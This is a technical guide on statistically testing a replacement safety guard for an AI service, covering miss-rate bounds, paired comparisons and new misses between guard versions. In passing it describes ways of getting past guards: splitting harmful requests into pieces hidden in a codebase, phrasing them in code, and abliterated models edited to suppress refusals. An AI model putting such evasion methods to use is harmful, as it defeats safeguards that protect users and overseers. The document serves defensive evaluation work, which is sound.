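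The results on these examples need to stay separate from the results on ordinary traffic. If a guard flags 20% of the hard harmless examples, that shows how badly it serves people who often send such requests, not what share of all users' requests it will flag.

### Languages, long inputs and conversations

English test results are a poor guide to a guard's performance in other languages. On TRACE's prompts, Llama Guard 4's F1 was 4 points below that of Llama Guard 3 (8B) in English but 16 points below in Chinese. Llama Guard 4 was the only one of the 18 guards tested that did worse in Chinese than in English, so the other guards' results would not have revealed the problem. Translating English examples quickly covers more languages, but it misses local slang, local targets of abuse and messages that mix languages.

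Length matters too, since Flash Lite missed many very long harmful prompts. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so their results do not cover longer conversations. They also describe attackers who split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, scatter them through a codebase, and ask the model to put them together. Cutting such an example short can remove one of the pieces, leaving harmless text labeled as harmful.

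Harm can also build up gradually over a conversation. Kang and colleagues included conversations in which the user's intent emerges over several turns, and found that guards did better on conversations than on single requests. That may be because more text gives a guard more evidence, or because model-written conversations make the intent plainer than real users do. An operator should not assume that conversations are easier in production.

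In long answers and conversations, the timing of a flag also matters, so each example should have a label for the point by which the guard must act. If users see the text as the model writes it, they may already have read the harmful part when the flag comes. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the guard flagged it at any point while the model was writing, and noted that this may underestimate how many attacks succeed.

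Output guards need test examples that include answers, because a guard can perform much worse on a different kind of text. WildGuard, a guard from the research institute AllenAI, had an F1 of 86 on TRACE's prompts but only 60 on the reasoning that models write before they answer. Harmful answers can be hard to obtain from a well-trained model because it refuses. Wu and colleagues therefore also used "abliterated" models, copies edited to suppress refusals. An operator with access to the protected model's weights could edit a copy in the same way to get harmful answers close to the protected model's style.

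### Wrong labels

If 2% of the "harmful" examples are really harmless, a perfect guard lets them through and appears to miss 2%. More generally,

measured catch rate = (1 − e) × c + e × g

where e is the share of examples wrongly labelled harmful, c is the true catch rate and g is the share of the wrongly labelled examples that the guard flags.

If 2% of the examples labelled harmful are actually harmless, a guard that catches 90% of harmful requests and correctly passes the mislabelled ones has a measured catch rate of 0.98 × 90%, or 88.2%. Its measured miss rate is therefore 11.8% instead of 10%. The hypothetical service requires the upper bound on the miss rate to be below 12%, so this guard would almost certainly fail even though its true miss rate is low enough.

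Comparing two guards on the same examples does not always cancel label errors. Suppose the 2% are false alarms by the old guard that a hurried reviewer confirmed as harmful. The old guard flags all of them and scores 90.2%. A new guard with the same true catch rate passes them and scores 88.2%, so the label errors alone use up the entire 2-point margin.

Errors are especially damaging when reviewers search unflagged traffic for misses. If a reviewer wrongly calls one harmless request in 1,000 harmful, 200,000 unflagged requests will yield about 200 false misses along with the one real miss. Even among the high-scoring requests, where there is one miss in 4,000, false misses would outnumber real ones four to one, so someone else has to check every reported miss before it enters the test set.

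Using language models as labellers saves work but does not remove errors the models share. Wu and colleagues took the majority vote of three models, each of which had to quote the passage that justified its label. Human annotators stepped in only when no model in the majority had given a quote that matched the text. If all three models made the same mistake but quoted real passages, no human would check the label. In tests of its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements by an automated grader to decide which images broke its policy, then measured what share of those images its guards caught. Repeating a judgement reduces random variation, but the measured catch rates still leave out any type of harm that the grader consistently overlooks.

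Human reviewers should not know which guard flagged an example. If they later correct the labels, they need to recheck a random sample or every example where either guard disagreed with the label. Rechecking only the new guard's misses, and removing the ones that turn out to be harmless, can only raise its score.

### When the guard follows a different policy

Some apparent label errors are differences in policy. In *POLY-GUARD*, OpenAI's older text-moderation service caught none of the harmful examples from finance and law. Its categories cover harms such as hate, violence and self-harm, so its developers probably didn't intend it to detect insider trading or forged evidence.

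The labels should follow the operator's policy even where the guard's categories don't cover it, because harmful requests outside those categories still reach the protected model. It helps to count these misses separately from those within the guard's categories, since lowering the threshold is unlikely to fix them. The operator may need a second guard for the missing categories, or a guard that can apply a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can perform better than this kind of guard.

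Public benchmarks need relabelling to match the service's own policy. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang et al.) criticises existing benchmarks for using categories that each organisation invented for itself, and bases its own on laws and published policies. That makes its labels easier to justify, but a service for security researchers may deliberately allow requests that *POLY-GUARD* labels harmful. Without relabelling, a guard that correctly allows those requests would be scored as missing harmful ones.

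### Keeping test examples out of training

If a guard has trained on the test examples or near-copies of them, its score partly measures memorization. A red-teamer who finds a technique that works may use it in hundreds of exchanges, so splitting the exchanges at random would put versions of the same attack in both the training and the test set.

Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by splitting the examples by person, so no red-teamer's work was in both sets. But they also tuned the weights of their combined guards on the test set, so the results for the combinations were not from completely unseen data. Because examples can influence a guard without being in its training data, an operator needs one set for adjusting settings and another for the final test. For synthetic examples, the equivalent of splitting by person is to keep all versions of the same original request in one set.

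The operator often cannot see what a purchased guard was trained on. Public benchmarks are the most likely to have leaked into its training data. The old guard may have been trained on the operator's own production cases, which gives it another advantage. To check for leakage, the operator can write new examples that follow the same policy as a public set and are similarly difficult. If a guard catches 95% of the public examples and 75% of the new ones, leakage is a likely explanation, although the new examples may have turned out harder.

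Examples written after the guard's release are safest, provided they stay private. Sending them to a hosted guard gives its provider a copy, so the operator should make sure the contract forbids training on them. If a provider asks to see the examples the guard missed to improve it, the operator can share them, but then needs new examples for the next test.

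## How many harmful examples a bound on the miss rate needs

A guard that catches all of 20 fresh harmful examples may still be poor, because a guard that misses 10% of harmful requests has a 12% chance of doing the same. Ruling out lower miss rates takes more examples. The basic calculations assume that the examples are independent and drawn at random from the harmful requests the guard will face. Real test sets usually break both assumptions to some extent, so the true uncertainty is larger than calculated.

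### Tests with no misses

If a guard misses a share p of harmful requests, it catches one random example with probability 1 − p, and n examples in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. After a test with no misses, the upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

With any higher miss rate, a perfect score would have been less than 5% likely. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

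p ≈ 3 / n

If a guard catches all n harmful examples in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Catching all of 300 examples therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 examples with no misses.

| Ceiling on the miss rate | Examples needed with no miss | What the ceiling allows in the invented service |
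|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24 | 60 misses a day |
| 1% | 299 | 5 misses a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 miss every 2 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 miss every 20 days |

The service would take 60 days to receive the number of harmful requests in the last row. The first row needs just 24 examples, but the old guard, which misses 10% of harmful requests, would catch all 24 only 8% of the time.

### When the guard misses some examples

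The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the calculation to tests with misses. If the guard misses k of n examples, the upper bound U is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = 0.05

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. With no misses, only the first term remains, which gives the earlier formula. Otherwise, statistical software can solve the equation for U.

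The upper bound can be far above the measured rate. The guard in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) missed 6 of 369 harmful examples, or 1.6%, which gives an upper bound of 3.2%. It also flagged 1 of 238 harmless examples, or 0.4%, which gives an upper bound of 2.0%. At that upper bound, the invented service would have about 200,000 false alarms a day.

### Plans that allow a few misses

A test that allows no misses often rejects good guards. Suppose the ceiling is 1% and the new guard's true miss rate is only 0.2%. It will still fail the 299-example test about 45% of the time. A larger test can allow some misses without becoming more lenient towards bad guards. Under each plan in the table, a guard that misses exactly 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing:

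| Examples | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the guard misses 0.2% | Chance of passing if it misses 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 76% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 87% | 39% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 98% | 57% |

Wrong labels make the zero-miss plan even less practical. If 1 in 200 of the "harmful" examples is actually harmless, a perfect guard is as likely to pass as one that misses 0.5% of correctly labeled harmful examples.

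The number of examples depends mostly on the gap between the guard's true miss rate and the ceiling it must stay below. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many examples a classifier needs for an 80% chance of showing that its error rate is below 10%. When they required this for 50 groups at once, a classifier with a true error rate of 5% needed 450 examples per group, and one with 9% needed 13,407. They counted errors among the items a classifier accepts rather than among harmful items, but the same arithmetic applies to a miss rate.

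The ceiling on the miss rate in the invented service is 12%. A new guard that misses 6% of harmful examples would need about 150 of them for an 80% chance of passing, while one that misses 10%, like the old guard, would need about 1,600. A rough estimate of the new guard's miss rate from a small preliminary test therefore helps the operator decide how many examples to collect.

Operators have to choose the plan before the test. An operator might start with 299 examples, extend the test to 473 if the guard misses any, and extend it to 628 if the guard fails again. A guard that misses exactly 1% of harmful examples then has a 9% chance of passing at one of the three stages, instead of 5%.

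Retraining the guard to fix its misses also restarts the count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is another long run in which it causes no failure.

### Several categories or several candidates

Testing each harm category at 95% confidence is enough if the new guard has to pass in all of them. The operator needs stricter tests if they act on each category separately, for example by using the new guard where it passes and keeping the old one elsewhere. If 12 categories all have miss rates exactly at the limit and their results are independent, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing 5% by the number of categories and using the result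 as the limit for each test. With a 1% ceiling on the miss rate and no misses allowed, each category then needs 546 harmful examples instead of 299, or 6,552 across all 12.

The number of examples needed per category rises slowly as categories are added. Priye and colleagues calculated that testing a classifier with a 5% error rate against a 10% limit requires 179 examples for one group, 450 per group for 50 groups and 600 per group for 500.

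The effect on good guards is more serious. A guard that misses 0.2% of harmful examples in each of 12 categories would pass all 12 zero-miss tests of 299 examples less than once in 1,000 attempts. If the operator used 1,049 examples and allowed five misses per category, the same guard would pass all 12 tests 78% of the time, but the operator would need 12,588 examples in total.

Merging categories reduces the number of harmful examples needed, but choosing the merger that gives the guard the best chance of passing may help little when error rates are estimated from limited data. Priye and colleagues simulated a similar choice. When they knew the true error rates, the best grouping raised the share of traffic they could certify by about 16 percentage points, compared with groups of roughly equal size. When they had to estimate the rates from limited data, the gain was only half a percentage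 point.

An operator choosing among several candidate guards can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them or retest the winner on fresh examples. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on repairing industrial images, includes both among its remedies. For five candidates and a 1% ceiling on the miss rate, dividing the 5% takes 459 examples with no misses, and retesting takes 598, in two sets of 299.

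### Examples that resemble each other

Test sets often contain many variants of the same prompt, and a guard that misses one variant is likely to miss others. The number of independent examples that the set is worth is roughly

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. A correlation of 0 means that variants are no more alike than other examples, and 1 means that the guard catches or misses all variants of a template together.

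With 3,000 prompts from 100 templates and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent examples is 3,000/9.7, or about 309. A perfect score would support an upper bound of about 1%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent prompts would support. Writing more variants of each template would hardly help, because 100 templates with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 333 independent examples. Drawing the 3,000 prompts from 300 templates instead would raise the effective number to about 811.

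A test with no misses provides no estimate of the correlation. The operator could estimate it from an older guard's misses on the same templates, or cautiously count each template as one example. With 100 templates, a perfect score would then give an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate.

Language models' errors can cluster strongly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. In each of three model-problem pairs it examined, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. For example, one model failed a problem about juggling mostly when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The models tested were not guards, but a guard that cannot read a particular code or slang word would probably miss most requests that use it.

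### Prior evidence and the limits of testing

A Bayesian analysis can reduce the number of examples needed by using evidence from before the test. The operator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible miss rates, and updates it with the results. In one convenient family of priors, the probability that the miss rate is above p is (1 − p)^b before the test and (1 − p)^(b + n) after the guard catches all n examples. This prior therefore counts as b examples that the guard has already caught.

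With b = 1, every miss rate is equally likely at the start, and establishing a 1% ceiling takes 298 examples, almost the same as without a prior. With b = 200, it takes only 99, but the operator is then already 87% sure before testing that the miss rate is below 1%.

A developer's record might support such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product will meet a requirement at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if n comparable products have all met it and nothing else is known. After five successful guards, that is 6/7, or about 86%. They consider the formula's assumptions optimistic because there is no good measure of how similar two software products are. A cheaper guard with a different design might have little in common with the previous five.

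Confidence in a very low failure rate has to rest almost entirely on prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that if testers start with no knowledge of a system's reliability, and it runs for some time without failing, it has an even chance of running that long again. An even chance of a billion hours without failure, the order of reliability demanded of some aircraft systems, would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. If they tested for only 1,000 hours, they could give the system an even chance of lasting a million only if they had given it nearly that chance before the test. On the same assumption of no prior knowledge, a guard that has caught 30,000 harmful requests in a row has about an even chance of catching the next 30,000, which is 60 days' worth in the invented service.

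According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Designers can instead build the whole system so that it does not depend on such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which leads designers to add separate safety mechanisms.

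If an operator adds a second guard and each guard misses 1% of harmful examples, the pair would miss 0.01% only if their misses were independent. Experiments with separately developed versions of the same program found a smaller gain from combining them than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. To show that the pair misses less than 0.01%, the operator would still need to test 29,956 harmful examples and find none that both guards miss.

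### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Several papers from 2026 estimate very low failure rates with far fewer samples than direct counting needs. Most of them study models that generate text and can answer the same request differently each time. For example, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them got a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts.

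A guard usually gives the same request the same score every time, so its miss rate depends on which requests arrive, not on random variation in its answers. This makes many of the new methods hard to apply to guards.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, collect answers from the altered model, and correct for the change:

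estimated failure rate = average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give answer x. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method assumes that the altered model produces all the kinds of harmful answer that the original can.

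Amplification and extrapolation also starts by making failures common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested it in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, using versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write secure code. They measured how fine-tuning had changed the model's word probabilities, then pushed the probabilities in the opposite direction until insecure code became common. At one such setting, they labelled about 1,000 outputs, measured the failure rate and how fast it was changing, and extrapolated back to the fine-tuned model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting, some of which were below 1 in 10,000.

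These estimates can be far too low, and a guard test with a similar error would make a dangerous guard look safe. In one of the largest errors, an extrapolated estimate was about eight times too low. In another task, the amplified model produced none of the programs responsible for the original model's failures, and importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) used a related method on another generating model, Qwen 3 4B.

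Kim and colleagues' method is closer to what a guard operator needs, because it varies the inputs. It learns which versions of a maths problem cause failures, tests those more often, and weights the results to recover the overall rate. In the best case, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs. However, the researchers knew how likely each version was because they had defined the distribution, and they reported results only where they had seen enough failures.

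An operator can use a simple form of this idea. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are in code, and the guard misses 8% of these and 0.2% of the rest, so its overall miss rate is 0.98%. If half the test examples are in code and the operator weights the two results by 10% and 90%, the test needs about half as many examples as a random sample of harmful requests would for the same precision. But the estimate depends on knowing the share of harmful requests in code. If the actual share is 20%, the overall miss rate is 1.76%.

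Subset simulation divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one sample in ten comes close to failure, one in ten of those comes closer, and so on for five steps, the probability of failure is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that measuring such a rate to within 10% takes about 100,000 samples with this method, compared with 10 million for direct counting.

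In their main language-model experiment, the researchers estimated how often attacks succeed against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Llama Guard 3 to decide which attacks had succeeded. Any harmful answer the guard missed therefore counted as safe. On average, the estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values, which were themselves uncertain by about 28%. When the researchers switched to a different style of attack, the error rose to about 42% until they recalibrated the method with new labels.

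The mathematical guarantee in *SCARCE* also bounds the error in the wrong direction for acceptance testing. With 95% probability, the estimate is no more than 20 times the true rate, but an operator needs assurance that the true rate is not far above the estimate. The version of subset simulation in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives unbiased estimates only if a fitted distribution matches the model's real activations.

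Guards provide scores, which could help an operator estimate how close a guard came to missing harmful examples. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses a method that extrapolates from the riskiest cases in a test set to a much larger number of cases in deployment. For a guard, the riskiest cases would be the harmful examples with the lowest scores. The method usually overestimates the risk, but it can underestimate it if the test set lacks a rare type of case that often causes failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) builds on the same method, but its experiments involved a language model keeping a password secret and an agent moving around a grid, not guards.

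### Formal guarantees for guards

Formal verification aims to prove that a guard flags every item in a defined region, including items that nobody has tested. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tested it on three guards that they trained to detect toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They defined the regions using the list of numbers that each guard computes just before its final score.

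They drew boxes around the numbers produced by known harmful prompts. The final score rises with a weighted sum of these numbers, so the lowest score in a box is always at a corner that can be calculated directly:

lowest sum = Σ min(wᵢ × lᵢ, wᵢ × uᵢ) + b

where wᵢ is the weight of the i-th number, lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper limits for it, and b is a constant. If the score at this corner is above the threshold, the guard flags everything in the box.

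None of the three guards passed. Each had boxes containing points that it would let through, and some of the known harmful prompts used to build the boxes scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070. A box that contains even one such prompt cannot pass, so the test is hard to pass for any guard that makes mistakes.

The researchers also fitted probability distributions to the harmful prompts and calculated how much of each distribution was above the guard's threshold. The result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages are not catch rates, and the Llama guard caught all 100 harmful examples in a separate test. Its 80% may partly reflect a simplified distribution that ignored correlations between the numbers. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its result to 100%, but it then flagged 59 of 100 harmless examples instead of 6.

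Even a successful proof would have covered only the guard's final step and only toxic text similar to the known examples. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem for software in general, because a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment rather than to the product in the real world. For a guard, that description would have to include harmful requests that nobody has thought of yet.

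## Comparing both guards on the same examples and on past failures

Two guards with the same catch rate can miss different requests. An operator who runs both on the same harmful examples can see which ones each guard missed, and needs fewer examples than if each guard had its own set. Testing the new guard on saved examples of past failures shows whether it repeats mistakes the operator has already fixed.

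### Four possible results for each example

For each harmful example, either both guards catch it, only the old guard does, only the new guard does, or neither does. Suppose the invented service runs both guards on 1,600 harmful examples, each at its own production threshold:

| | New guard catches | New guard misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guard catches | 1,362 | 82 | 1,444 |
| Old guard misses | 78 | 78 | 156 |
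| Total | 1,440 | 160 | 1,600 |

The old guard catches 90.25% and the new one 90%. These similar totals hide most of the change, because the guards disagree on 160 examples, or 10%. The 82 examples that only the old guard caught are new misses. The loss in catch rate depends only on the disagreements:

loss = (b − c) / n

where b is the number of examples that only the old guard catches, c is the number that only the new guard catches, and n is the number of all examples. Here the loss is 4/1,600, or 0.25 percentage points.

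Medical researchers use the same design. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which stroke patients receive two ward rounds on the same day, one from a neurologist on site and one from a neurologist by video. The researchers want to know whether the video assessments are correct about as often as the on-site ones. Since both neurologists see the same patients, neither gets the easier cases.

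In such studies, one of the two results is sometimes missing. Hengelbrock and colleagues present a method that also uses these incomplete pairs, but it assumes that whether a result is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been. This assumption can fail for guards, since a long, complicated prompt may be both more likely to time out and harder to classify. Dropping such prompts would make the new guard look better than it is. It is safer to score a time-out according to what would happen in production, so it counts as a miss if the service fails open.

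### McNemar's test and Tango's interval

McNemar's test checks whether the disagreements favor one guard more than chance would explain. If the guards are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In the example, z is 4/√160, or 0.32, far below the 1.645 needed to show a loss at the one-sided 5% level. With only a few disagreements, the operator can calculate the coin-toss probability directly. If all five disagreements go against the new guard, for instance, the probability is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

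McNemar's test suits a superiority criterion. For non-inferiority, the operator needs an upper bound on the loss, and the simplest one is the Wald bound:

upper bound = (b − c) / n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

This gives a bound of 1.55 points, which is below the 2-point margin, so the new guard passes. If the operator treated the results as two separate samples instead of pairs, the bound would be 1.98 points.

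The Wald bound fails when disagreements are rare. If the two guards gave identical verdicts on 100 grave examples, it would be exactly zero, as though 100 examples could rule out any loss at all. Tango's interval avoids this. For each possible loss θ, it uses the disagreement rates that would best explain the data if θ were the true loss, and checks whether the observed result would then be too unlikely. The upper bound is the value of θ above the observed loss at which

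(b − c − nθ) / √(n × (2q + θ(1 − θ))) = −1.645

where q is the best-fitting share of examples that only the new guard catches. For the 1,600 examples, the bound is 1.56 points, almost the same as the Wald bound. For the 100 identical verdicts, it is 2.6 points, so the guard would fail. Hengelbrock and colleagues point out that Tango's interval matches a standard non-inferiority test by Nam, which becomes McNemar's test when the margin is zero.

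*Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Erdoğan and Gülhan, 2016) compares these and other intervals on data from two allergy tests. The methods gave similar results for 122 patients allergic to nickel but differed more for 28 patients allergic to a chromium compound. In the simulation studies the paper reviews, the Wald interval does badly in small samples, while Tango's tends to be somewhat too wide. When replacing a guard, an interval that is slightly too wide is better than one that is too narrow, because the error keeps the old guard in place.

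### How many examples a paired test needs

Hengelbrock and colleagues give the variance of the estimated loss as (d − θ²)/n, where d is the share of examples on which the guards disagree. If the guards are equally good, θ is zero and the standard error is √(d/n). For the test to have the desired chance of success, the margin m must be at least (z_a + z_b) standard errors wide, which gives

n = (z_a + z_b)² × d / m²

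z_a is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% error, and z_b is 0.842 for 80% power, so an equally good guard passes 80% of the time. If the two guards disagree on 10% of examples, a 2-point margin requires about 1,546 examples and a 1-point margin about 6,183. With separate examples for each guard and a 10% miss rate, the 2-point margin would require about 2,782 per guard, or 5,564 in total.

The number of examples needed also depends on the new guard's true catch rate. If it is 1 point lower than the old guard's, only 1 point of the margin is left and the test needs about four times as many examples. If it is 1 point higher, about 690 are enough.

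Disagreement is hard to predict, but the two catch rates limit it. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range as

|c(old) − c(new)| ≤ d ≤ c(old) + c(new) − 2 × c(old) × c(new)

For two guards that each catch 90%, d is between 0% and 18%. At 18%, the guards' misses are unrelated and the test needs 2,782 examples, which is still half the total needed with separate samples. If the guards disagree on 5% of examples, the test needs 773.

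An operator can plan for 18%, or start with a few hundred examples and have a script report only the number of disagreements. The operator can't tell from that number which guard is ahead, so using it to set the final sample size does little to bias the result.

The invented service applies its 2-point margin to grave and mild harms separately, so it needs 1,546 examples of each, which is as many grave requests as it receives in a month. Even then, if the results are independent, an equally good guard passes both tests only 64% of the time. With 2,141 examples of each, it passes both 81% of the time.

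### When a better total hides new misses

Now suppose a different new guard does better overall. The operator tests it on 7,000 harmful items, as many as the service receives in two weeks:

| | New guard catches | New guard misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old guard catches | 6,000 | 300 | 6,300 |
| Old guard misses | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Total | 6,450 | 550 | 7,000 |

The new guard catches 450 items that the old guard missed but misses 300 that the old guard caught. Its catch rate is 92.1%, compared with 90% for the old guard, and McNemar's test gives very strong evidence that it is better on this mix of items. If every miss does equal harm and the mix stays the same, the operator should switch.

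The mix may not stay the same, however. Suppose 700 of the items are written in code, and 200 of the 300 new misses are among them:

| Caught | Old guard | New guard |
|---|---|---|
| In code (700) | 630 (90%) | 440 (63%) |
| Not in code (6,300) | 5,670 (90%) | 6,010 (95%) |
| All (7,000) | 6,300 (90%) | 6,450 (92%) |

People who want harmful answers will tend to use whatever gets past the guard. Once more than about 17% of harmful requests are in code, the new guard catches fewer harmful requests than the old one would.

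The operator should read the new misses, sort them by type of harm, language, length and technique, and check their scores. Lowering the threshold slightly may catch a miss that scored just below it, but a score near zero suggests that the guard does not recognize that kind of request. Sorting 300 items in enough ways will produce some clusters by chance, so the operator should confirm a suspected weakness on fresh examples.

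### Negative flips in other models

In machine learning, a negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The term comes from image classification. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two networks that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced about 3% negative flips.

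Language models show the same pattern. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned successive versions of several models on the same tasks. Between Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. Flips were generally more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Guard swaps meant to save money may therefore be prone to flips, because the new guard is often about as good as the old one.

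Published flip rates are not always comparable. Yan and colleagues divide the flips by all items, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the items that the old model got right. For the 300 new misses above, the rates are 4.3% and 4.8%, but the gap is much wider when the old model is weak. In one Mistral update, the new version failed 55% of the competition maths problems that the old version had solved, although accuracy rose by 1.8 points. The old version had solved only 449 problems, so the flips were a small share of the whole test. A guard that catches 90% is more like Qwen2.5 on school maths, where the old model solved about nine problems in ten and 2.6% of those flipped.

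Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which items would flip. They tested the models' confidence, changes in their output probabilities and changes in their internal activations across five updates and six benchmarks. No signal was best everywhere, and combining signals rarely helped. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence ranked a flipped item above an unflipped one 59% to 63% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The figure rose to between 82% and 85% only among items that the old model had answered correctly. An operator therefore cannot count on confidence scores to find the new misses, but can find them directly by running both guards on known harmful examples.

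A new model can also be vulnerable to attacks on particular items that the old model resisted. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, studied seven image classifiers built to withstand small, deliberate changes to an image, and attacked each one separately. Even when the new model was more robust on average, for about 2% to 6% of the images an attack succeeded against the new model but none had succeeded against the old one. Stored attacks, like old red-team transcripts, would not reveal weaknesses of this kind in a new guard.

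### Reducing new misses during training

None of these studies tested guards, but several tried training methods that a guard's developer could adapt. Yan and colleagues used focal distillation, which penalizes the new model for giving different outputs from the old one, with a larger penalty (six times as large in their best version) on items that the old model got right. Giving those items more weight in ordinary training reduced flips much less, from 6.44% to 5.72%.

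Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied text classifiers, which are closer to guards. They continued training the old model on a larger dataset, then mixed the weights of the two versions:

final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

A larger α means fewer flips but gives up more of the improvement. The developer can choose α after training. Echterhoff and colleagues instead trained a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra weights that keeps the new model close to the old one where the new model would otherwise make mistakes.

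| Method | Negative flips, as a share of all items | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44% to 2.35% | Error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44% to 1.70% | About 16 times the parameters |
| Mixing weights (Schumann and colleagues) | 3.3% to 1.4%, 3.0% to 0.8% and 3.4% to 1.5% on three datasets | Needs both models' weights and the same architecture |
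| Compatibility adapter (Echterhoff and colleagues) | 10.3% to 6.1% in the best case | Little help when the new model is much better |

The ensembles also lowered the error rate, but both the old and new models were ensembles, so an operator whose old guard is a single model cannot expect the same result. Mixing weights adds no computation when the classifier runs. It brought no gain in one of six settings, where the update added a new class to a news classifier. It also cannot help when the new guard is a smaller model, because the two sets of weights do not match. The adapter lost the most accuracy, 3 points, in an update where the old model had solved only 3% of the maths problems. Flips in that update fell by just 2% in relative terms. In one update on the test of language understanding, flips rose from 3.1% to 3.3% of all answers.

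Preventing ordinary flips can weaken a model against attacks. When Angioni and colleagues applied focal distillation to ten updates of their robust classifiers, ordinary flips fell by 1.6 points on average, but the share of images on which attacks succeeded rose by 15 points. Adding attacked images to the training reduced that increase to about 4 points, so training only on ordinary images probably caused much of it. A third method, which also kept the new model close to its robust starting version, almost eliminated the increase but reduced robustness flips by only 0.2 points. A guard developer who trains against new misses should therefore include attack prompts.

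In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar penalty while training language models on people's preferences. They counted a flip when a judge preferred the old model's answer. On Chinese questions about safety and responsibility, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the penalty cut flips from 53.6% to 28.0% with one training method and from 20.1% to 16.1% with another. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, flips fell from 32.2% to 28.3%, but the new model's win rate also fell, from 50.0% to 44.1%.

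An exact copy of the old guard would have no new misses, but it would not catch anything the old guard missed either. When a developer advertises a low flip rate, the operator should therefore ask for both the number of new misses and the number of old misses the new guard catches.

Operators who buy a guard usually cannot retrain it, but they can keep the old guard running and block whatever either guard flags. In the example with 7,000 items, this would catch 6,750, or 96%. It would also produce the false alarms of both guards and remove any saving from the swap. It costs less to run the old guard only on the kinds of input where the new one is weak, such as text in code.

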